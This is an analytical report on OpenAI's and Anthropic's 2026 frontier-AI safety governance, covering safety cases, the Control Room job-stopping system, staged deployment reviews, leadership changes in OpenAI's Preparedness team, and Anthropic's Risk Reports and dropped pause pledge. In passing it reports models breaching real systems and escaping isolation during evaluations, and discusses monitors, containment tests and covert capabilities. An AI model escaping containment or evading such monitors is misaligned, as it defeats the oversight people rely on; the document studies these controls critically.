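The incident took place 23 days after the largest run came off hold, while the stricter August rules were in force, so those rules had not been enough to keep every model isolated. OpenAI's response went further than the 2025 framework required. If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires it only to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, not to pause.

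A failed safeguard is a useful reason to pause work because nobody has to estimate the model's capability or decide whether it has crossed a threshold first. A rule requiring such pauses would need to specify which failures are serious enough, since staff might become reluctant to report small faults if each one stopped all training.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers of dangerous technology in other industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using them for decisions about both developing and deploying AI, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development.

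A safety case differs from a set of test results because it has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. A simplified case for a training run might argue that the run is acceptably safe for the following reasons:

- the model cannot reach the internet, as shown by the failure of skilled red-teamers to get it there
- if it did, monitors would notice, as shown by their results on simulated incidents
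- after an alert, staff could stop it before it did serious harm, as shown by timed drills

A reviewer can then challenge each step, for example by asking whether the red-teamers are less capable than the model or the simulated incidents are too easy. They can also ask whether one failure would undermine several steps at once. This makes weak assumptions easier to find, but a safety case written to win approval can still leave out the evidence against it, so the choice of reviewer matters.

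OpenAI divided its guidelines into technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of AI capability bring new and complex behaviour. OpenAI cannot know in advance everything a model will learn in training, whereas engineers can usually inspect a reactor's design before it is built.

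Six weeks later, OpenAI made an approved safety case a requirement for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. It announced the rule alongside Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how the system works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the system that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor or a staff member cancels the job, Control Room refuses its later requests. If Control Room fails, the model produces no output for any job.

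OpenAI put the check in the shared system that runs its models because researchers write and change their own code all the time. One well-tested control is easier to maintain than hundreds of separate ones, and researchers cannot forget to include it.

After someone decides to stop a job, the model can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to reduce to zero. Most of the delay is likely to come earlier, because the monitoring OpenAI described in August aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and someone may then need time to decide what to do. Control Room cannot undo what a model has already done. Faster detection would therefore improve safety much more than removing the last 35 seconds.

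In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an ideal it was working towards, and by November every research job with an agent needed an approved one. Such a fast change also raises a question about quality, and the approved documents are probably much simpler than the safety cases used for aircraft. They could still be valuable if they make researchers state what a model can reach and how they would stop it, but they will add little if staff copy them from one job to the next.

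OpenAI plans to make searches by auditor agents a core source of evidence for its safety cases. It also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI does not specify in the post how many signs would require a pause, so these decisions also depend on judgement.

### Reviews before internal use and release

By October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had reached a similar view of when risks arise. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several risk management practices, especially as risks now emerge during development. A review just before release is too late if the model can already cause harm while running in a research cluster.

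The safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November separate three stages, each with its own mix of protections.

| Stage | What the model can do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Train, take tests and do other work in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring, with no live internet access in frontier training |
| Internal deployment | Do practical work for OpenAI's staff, with access to more of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, limits built into the surrounding systems and real-time monitoring |
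| External deployment | Work for people and organisations outside OpenAI | Alignment and limits built into the surrounding systems, with monitoring in most settings |

OpenAI relies most on isolation during research because that is when it has the least evidence about how a model behaves. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, to test containment against attackers as capable as the models it has to contain. Strict isolation would make a model useless once employees use it for real work, so the company then has to trust the model's behaviour more.

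This makes the move to internal use one of the most important decisions in the process. A model can gain access to company code and messages before any customer has used it, when OpenAI's evidence about its behaviour still comes mostly from research and tests. If the model behaves differently with more access, employees may be the first to find out. To limit any damage, OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

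OpenAI also tests how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before deployment. Cheating is easier to catch when the intention appears in the model's written reasoning. If a new model were more capable but harder to monitor, its safeguards could weaken even though nobody had changed them.

The staged November process fills a gap in the 2025 framework, which covered only some agents for internal use. Under that framework, a High rating required safeguards against misalignment during internal use only if the rating was in cybersecurity. The November process requires a review of every frontier model before internal use, whichever threshold the model has reached.

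The process is less clear about who can refuse. If the Safety Advisory Group does not review a decision, a review by the team that built the model would be a much weaker check than the group's own. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a programme under which METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so outsiders will see part of the process.

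### The rewrite of the framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The safety posts it listed between 7 October and 9 November do not include one, and on 16 November Kumari still described the framework's methods in terms that match the 2025 version. Neither the October revision of the Model Spec nor the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 replaces the Preparedness Framework.

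OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary, so a review was due by April 2026. It announced the rewrite four months later. A delay is understandable, because the company's practices were changing every few weeks and it wanted outside organisations to take part. Rules it wrote in August would already have needed changes after the September stop.

But the delay means the published rules don't match what OpenAI does. The 2025 framework still contains no safeguards for a Critical model, although the company has released one. The monitoring requirement, the safety cases and the staged reviews appear in separate announcements. The Safety Advisory Group must review changes to the framework and make a recommendation, but the public has no comparable assurance about changes to practices that OpenAI describes only in a blog post.

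The difference will matter when OpenAI next has a model that may be Critical, especially in biology or self-improvement. The published text would require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI might argue that the measures it built for Astra were enough, but many of them address cyber misuse and would do little to stop someone from making a pathogen.

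## How OpenAI's team has been led, staffed and reorganised

Three people have publicly led OpenAI's Preparedness team since 2023, and none held the post for a full year. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denies. The 2025 framework does not specify which staff test the models or write the reports, so the quality of that work depends heavily on how OpenAI organises it and whom it puts in charge.

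### Three heads and a long vacancy

| Period | Head of the team | Next role |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | Work on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Healthcare uses of AI at OpenAI |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody publicly named | |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Implications of self-improving AI at OpenAI |

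OpenAI told its staff in July 2024 that Madry would move to another job in its research organisation, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. OpenAI made no public announcement. A few days later, US senators wrote to Sam Altman about safety at the company, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. The timing does not show why OpenAI moved him. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with any real power. If this one anonymous opinion is right, the team's influence depended more on its head than on the written rules.

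Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, began running the team day to day. Lilian Weng led Safety Systems, a separate and broader group, until she left in November 2024, and Johannes Heidecke succeeded her. Five senior employees, including Madry and Weng, joined the company's new safety committee in May 2024. By April 2025, only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs.

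Candela announced in April 2025 that he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare three weeks earlier, because he wanted to return to hands-on work after years in management. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that all safety governance now came under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal had led for two months. Several teams shared the preparedness work, each focusing on an area such as capabilities, evaluations or mitigations. OpenAI was therefore already describing the work as split among teams more than a year before the Financial Times reported that it had disbanded the Preparedness team.

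For about ten of the 33 months between the team's launch and July 2026, OpenAI had no publicly named head of preparedness. The work continued during that time, and in July 2025 OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. This is good evidence that the rating procedure can work without a head, at least for a while. But staff may still find it hard to know who is responsible for what. Another former employee told Obsolete about never being sure which promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them or who was responsible for them. The employee was talking about safety procedures generally and may have been describing an earlier period.

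OpenAI had already dissolved two other teams concerned with advanced AI, according to Business Insider: Superalignment in May 2024, after both of its leaders left, and AGI Readiness that October, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned.

### The job OpenAI advertised

On 27 December 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness. He warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). The advertised salary was up to $555,000 a year, plus equity.

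OpenAI's job listing placed the post within Safety Systems, which Madry had described two years earlier as a separate team from Preparedness, covering different risks. The new head would be the "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, threat models and mitigations, which OpenAI wanted to form one "coherent, rigorous, and operationally scalable safety pipeline". For instance, a threat model for a cyberattack should determine both what testers measure and which safeguards engineers build.

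The head would also interpret test results, make sure they informed launch decisions and revise the Preparedness Framework as new risks appeared. The head had broad responsibility for the evidence and safeguards but could not veto launches.

Altman said the job would cover the effect of AI on users' mental health, along with cybersecurity, biology and self-improving systems. The listing concerns new risks of severe harm and does not mention mental health. A head who took on both would have had to divide their time between harms that users were already reporting and disasters that had not happened. Existing harms usually produce more complaints, so they could easily take time away from preparing for disasters.

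OpenAI wanted the head to have deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field. It also asked for experience running rigorous evaluations and leading technical teams, and the ability to make high-stakes judgements under uncertainty. Experience in threat modelling, biosecurity or cybersecurity was only "nice to have". That makes sense for someone who coordinates specialists, but it means the specialists have to be good and the head has to know when to rely on them.

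OpenAI has not published the size of the team. In the listing, it called the team "small" and "high-impact" and expected the head to work with research, engineering, product and policy staff. Numbers for other groups give a rough idea of the scale of OpenAI's safety work. The mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission, had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. His estimate covers more than the Preparedness team.

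Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, as Tang (2026) reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. Scandinaro had spent about nine months on Anthropic's technical staff. Before that he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on synthetic data for the Gemini models, according to Mint's *Things to move fast*. Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met and said they would work closely on changes across the company. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and wrote that there was not much time to prepare.

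Two days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Scandinaro could have had little involvement in that assessment. He was head while OpenAI's models went from High towards Critical, and he changed jobs just before the company announced that Astra might have reached Critical.

### Safety and research under one vice president

In the second week of July 2026, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to employees that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*). Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

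Chen said OpenAI merged the teams because it was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He told Zeff that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a serious argument, because separate safety teams tend to hear about models late. Safety staff who worked alongside the researchers might have seen sooner that Astra could be Critical.

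But faster releases also make it more important that someone can argue for delay. If Glaese is responsible for both research progress and safety, she may settle a conflict between them before anyone outside her organisation hears about it. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, places her under Chen, who runs research. The newsletter is a minor source, but its account fits Chen's role in announcing the change. A specialist who thought a model was too dangerous to release would therefore have to persuade Jain, Glaese and Chen, unless they went directly to the Safety Advisory Group or used the company's procedure for raising concerns.

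According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. If so, the company had either abandoned the earlier arrangement or let it lapse.

Other people with experience of these decisions left at about the same time. Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Her one-year term as chair may have ended before then, so the group did not necessarily lose its leader. One source told Axios that the wider departures, which included senior commercial executives, were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That may explain some of them, but OpenAI still had fewer people who remembered how it had made earlier safety decisions.

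### Did OpenAI disband the team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut down the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's detailed account of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI had assigned biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects to senior staff in existing teams, and Scandinaro had moved to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Other outlets repeated the report, including CTech in *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, but they do not independently confirm it because they rely on the same newspaper.

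On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

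The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest:

| Question | The Financial Times, as TNW relays it | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No, since the end of July | Yes |
| Who is responsible for each subject? | Senior staff in existing teams | A research leader for each of three subjects |
| Whom do these people report to? | Not stated | Saachi Jain |

The disagreement is therefore about whether these people still form a team. If the specialists still meet, share tests and write a joint report on each model, OpenAI can reasonably call them a team even though Scandinaro no longer leads them. "Disbanded" is the better description if they work separately and share only a manager. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing who leads the team, how many people work on it and who combines their findings, but its reply to TNW included none of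 this.

The denial also does not show that the July changes were minor. The three leaders it named each match one of the framework's three Tracked Categories, so every subject with fixed thresholds has someone in charge. The company named no one for the Research Categories, such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards. Alignment staff may cover these, but the company did not say so. It also did not say who looks for dangers that fit no category, a job that the 2023 framework gave to the Preparedness team.

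Under OpenAI's published rules, the chief executive or a delegate decided whether a model was critical, so TNW was wrong to write that a named team used to own that decision. TNW also wrote that the decision now belongs to senior people in the teams that ship products, but by OpenAI's account the subject leaders report to the head of safety, not to product managers.

TNW called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. That count depends on the Financial Times being right. The safer comparison is with April 2025, when OpenAI itself said that several teams shared the work. Eight months later, it advertised for one person to lead all of it. This suggests the company had found the earlier arrangement inadequate, though it may just have expected much more work as models improved.

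### Who is head of preparedness now?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. The others are the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process. OpenAI must present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for following the European code.

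The head of preparedness can therefore propose a change but not approve one. Losing this right would matter little in practice, because Jain or the advisory group could make the same proposal. But the head was the only individual on OpenAI's list whose main job was to track severe-harm capabilities. If Jain now fills both safety posts, one person holds two of the roles on the list.

OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor to Scandinaro as of early December 2026. Jain is the most likely person to be responsible for Preparedness, since all three subject leaders report to her. The spokesperson called her "our head of safety" in August, a month after she became interim head of safety systems. Leading safety systems is a much larger job than running Preparedness, and OpenAI has not said that she also holds the title of head of Preparedness.

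The question is more pressing because OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and its job listing for the head of Preparedness made that person responsible for refining the document. OpenAI announced the rewrite the same day it denied disbanding the team, about three weeks after Scandinaro reportedly changed jobs. The company may have given the work to someone well qualified, but outsiders do not know who is responsible for it.

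Madry has also come back to OpenAI. He left in May 2026 and announced on 19 October that he would work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), Pachocki wrote that he had asked Madry to help work out the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should affect OpenAI's strategy. In the posts included in that report, none of the three men says that Madry will run Preparedness again. His new job is closer to deciding how fast the company should move than to testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but his experience could still help the people who do those tests.

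Earlier that month, David Robinson resigned. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, and he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company's culture is broken, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He left within about two months of the change in who produced much of OpenAI's safety evidence.

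### One team or specialists in several teams

The main argument for a central team is that severe risks can span several subjects. Suppose a biology specialist reports that a model could help a novice, but that monitoring would catch the novice in time. A cyber specialist separately finds that the same model could disable that kind of monitoring. Each report may be sound on its own, but the second finding undermines the first report's conclusion. The Safety Advisory Group should notice this, but it meets to review reports that others have prepared. People who work on all the subjects every day are more likely to notice it before the reports are final.

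A central team can also be more independent of deadlines. If a biology specialist wants a six-week laboratory study and the launch is two weeks away, it helps if the specialist's manager isn't responsible for the launch date. According to Obsolete, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's safety practices were still rigorous and that the criticism was not very fair. The merger of safety and research came more than a year later, so it did not create the pressure to launch quickly, but it could make it harder to resist.

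A central team has a head whom directors, regulators and reporters can question. When three subject leaders divide the work, each can truthfully say that the overall judgement was someone else's job. Jain could answer for that judgement, but she also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

One argument for placing specialists inside research teams is that they can see a training run while it is happening, learn about a new technique before anyone writes it up and ask the engineer who built a tool how it fails. They may also get problems fixed faster, because they can ask for a change the same day, while a reviewer outside the team may have to write a report and wait. TNW adds that a company can end up filing warnings with a central team instead of acting on them.

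People who work together towards a launch tend to share the same assumptions, and a specialist may hesitate to criticise colleagues who will influence a promotion. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, none of whom was reported to be in the Preparedness team. The company said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers disputed this and said they had warned about new model designs that would be harder to understand, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but employees who believe the researchers may become more cautious about what they say.

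OpenAI's record does not show that either arrangement is better. OpenAI had a separate team with a named head when it underestimated the model involved in the Hugging Face attack, although judging capability was that team's central task. About a week after the team was reportedly disbanded, OpenAI recognised that Astra might be Critical and restricted work on it, so the function survived the change in some form. This is weaker evidence that the new structure works well, because the staff were probably using tests and threat models from before the reorganisation.

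### What the three-lines model adds

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, and who must also control it. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who set standards, advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board so that managers cannot easily suppress their findings.

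At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model and the engineers who build its safeguards are the first line of defence. A preparedness team that tests the model and questions whether the safeguards are good enough is the second. Specialists are useful in both lines, so a company does not have to choose between them. For example, a biologist in a research team can help build a filter for dangerous requests, while another outside the team tries to show that the filter fails.

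The model also shows a problem with the old arrangement. OpenAI's listing made the head of preparedness responsible both for coordinating mitigations and for the tests and threat models the company would use to judge them. Someone who has spent months building a safeguard has a reason to believe it works. Restoring the 2025 job as advertised would therefore make one person clearly responsible for preparedness, but that person's assessment of the mitigations would be only partly independent.

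The July 2026 structure is weaker in this respect. The subject leaders may still challenge the researchers, but both groups now report to the same vice president. This is like a bank's loan reviewers reporting to the executive responsible for making the loans. The Safety Advisory Group provides another second-line check, but leadership appoints its members, and they depend on evidence from staff under Glaese.

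The third line, internal audit, is the hardest to find at OpenAI. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes legal and compliance reviews of whether the company's risk management follows the framework, and assessments of the framework itself at least once a year. It does not describe an internal audit team that examines safety work and reports to the board. The Safety and Security Committee can ask questions, but its members are directors with other jobs who need someone else to investigate for them.

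An internal auditor could answer some of those questions without being a world expert in virology. The auditor could check whether staff set the indicative thresholds before they saw the scores, whether they tested every model the framework covers, and whether the summary that reached Altman included the specialists' doubts. After the Hugging Face incident, an auditor could have looked for other models that OpenAI was not monitoring. With these factual checks, the committee would not have to rely on the people it was checking.

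An audit would be much less useful for deciding whether the threat model is right, because a company can follow a poor procedure perfectly. Auditors also need stable rules to check against, and OpenAI's practices changed every few weeks in the second half of 2026. Extra lines of defence can even make people careless if each group assumes that another will catch its mistakes.

The most useful change OpenAI could make would be to keep specialists close to the models but give a small separate group the job of combining and challenging their findings. That group would need its own budget and a direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Its head, like Scandinaro, would have no power to stop a launch. But the head could tell the directors about a serious objection without first getting approval from the people responsible for building the model.

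## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers divide the work

OpenAI's heads of preparedness could advise on a launch but not stop it. Anthropic gives more power to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve decisions about developing and releasing models in light of the company's risk assessments. Google DeepMind relies on committees. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have published rules for acting on a dangerous test result but give little detail about who has to act.

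### Testing and Risk Reports at Anthropic

Anthropic divides preparedness work among at least three teams. The Frontier Red Team studies threats such as biological weapons. The Alignment Science team studies whether models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) lists Jan Leike, who formerly co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, as the head of Alignment Science. According to Anthropic, the Safeguards team works with outside experts to test models against the company's usage policy.

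Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports, which have drawn on this work since February 2026. "Internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft each report. The policy doesn't specify which teams these experts come from, so the same person may test a model, interpret the result and write the conclusion.

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic mainly had to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether it had the matching safeguards. In a Risk Report, Anthropic must also assess how much risk remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must report any notable cases in which its safeguards changed or fell short of what the previous report described.

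Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days after recognising them to publish the analysis, so staff may use the model for weeks before outsiders learn of the risks. However, the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on a review before internal deployment.

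The same report divides its case on misalignment into eight claims that readers can challenge separately, as in a safety case. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. Another is that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe from the faults Anthropic knows about. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

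### How Anthropic challenges its own conclusions

Before approving a Risk Report, Anthropic asks staff to check it for weak methods and missing evidence. Their comments go to the decision-makers with the report, and then to the board, so an objection can reach the board even if the people who wrote the report reject it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets employees request a summary of the evidence but doesn't provide for their comments to go to the board.

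At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance saw it, but now most of them see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change because some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. That is a fair reason, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if a redaction hides something important.

Anthropic also had its model Claude review the August report, and published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes three criticisms from it. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that Claude rated among the most informative about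 model alignment. The company called the criticisms fair but still published the report.

Claude is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, since Anthropic trained it and the report assesses Claude models. But its review revealed to the public that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the company's estimate of the risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports. He learned many alarming things from the August edition that Anthropic did not have to disclose. In praising it, he assumed that the company had not quietly left out the worst.

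Three METR researchers wrote an external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They call it relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

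Under the policy, reviewers have more freedom in a full external review, where only confidentiality limits what they may publish. But Anthropic must hold a full review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its redactions would stop readers from judging the conclusions. By August 2026 Anthropic had not concluded that any model was past that threshold, so it could have published its reports without any outside review unless the Trust asked for one.

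### The officer, the chief executive and the Trust

Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what Anthropic should do about development or release. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The officer also oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it, and interprets it when its meaning is unclear.

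The policy does not name the officer. Jared Kaplan took over the post from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish in October 2024, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan. Kaplan is also the chief science officer, and Observer reports that he helps oversee the development of the company's foundation models.

In the three-lines model, Kaplan therefore belongs to both the first line and the second. He knows the models well and has the standing to object to a release, but he would be stopping work that is partly his own. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff report a suspected breach of the policy to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report concerns the officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it.

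About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. Such checks seem useful, because when Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly mattered, and had left basic elicitation techniques out of others, which can make a dangerous model look safe.

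The board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report after Amodei and the officer have approved it. They must approve it themselves only if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, Anthropic argues that its models add relatively little danger because other companies' models already create so much. Requiring the extra approval is a valuable check, since any developer could use this argument to excuse almost any release. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. As a question of interpretation, that judgment falls to the officer, who has already approved the report.

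The Trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, through a special class of shares. Its trustees, chaired by the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah, have no financial stake in the company. The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees opposed a model's release, they would have to persuade or replace the directors, and Anthropic might have released the model by then.

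Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. These powers are easier to use than the Trust's earlier ones, and they let the trustees get evidence from people whom Amodei and Kaplan did not pick alone.

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed that the board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The filing gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on the remaining directors and on general shareholder matters. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, will sit on the nominations and corporate governance committee.

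In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the Trust protects Anthropic from outside investors better than it protects the public from a bad decision that the founders and employees both support.

### How version 3 dropped the pledge to pause

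On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed Anthropic's original pledge to pause scaling or delay deployment if its safety procedures fell behind its models.

Anthropic presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest. Its main reason for dropping the pledge was that the overall danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member objected to the company tying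 itself "to the mast".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to admit the change openly, but argues that it broke promises others had relied on, making it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. This matters for Anthropic's own argument, because if the danger depends on every developer, the companies need agreements, and agreements do little good if a company may withdraw when competition increases. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

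The argument about competitors is strongest when a rival's model is equally dangerous and available. It is weaker when Anthropic is ahead, because pausing would delay a danger that nobody else is about to create. It also does little to justify running an unsafe model inside the company, where the model could sabotage Anthropic's own research whatever competitors do.

Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It could also have made a smaller change by keeping the pledge and adding an exception for when a competitor actually went ahead without safeguards. OpenAI's framework is closer to this approach, since OpenAI must confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model before relaxing its own requirements.

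Two promises to delay remain in version 3.4, both for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those past its threshold for automated AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, in which case it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

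Neither promise would apply if Anthropic and a careless rival were both about to automate AI research. The first would not apply because Anthropic would have no clear lead, and the second because the rival would not be safe. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay in the kind of race it gave as its reason for changing the policy. If it used the rival's behaviour to justify going ahead, it would have to publish its reasoning and get approval from the board and the Trust.

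Anthropic replaced some of its old commitments with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public goals with target dates. It says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken them just because it cannot meet them. In February 2026 it set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of meeting this goal.

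Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties the company had run on its biological weapons filters. A dated goal gives outsiders something definite to check, but Anthropic set this one and judged its own success, and missing it would not have stopped a release.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

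Anthropic paused some work in the summer of 2026 after finding that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Neither promise to delay required this, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model was highly capable. Under the policy, the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which it had made explicit in April after readers asked. Anthropic used its discretion to be more careful than its rules required, as OpenAI did when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

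The pauses are good evidence that Anthropic will accept delays after something has gone wrong, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that only its tests predict, which was the purpose of the old pledge. They were also narrower than that pledge, covering certain environments and evaluations rather than all training of more powerful models.

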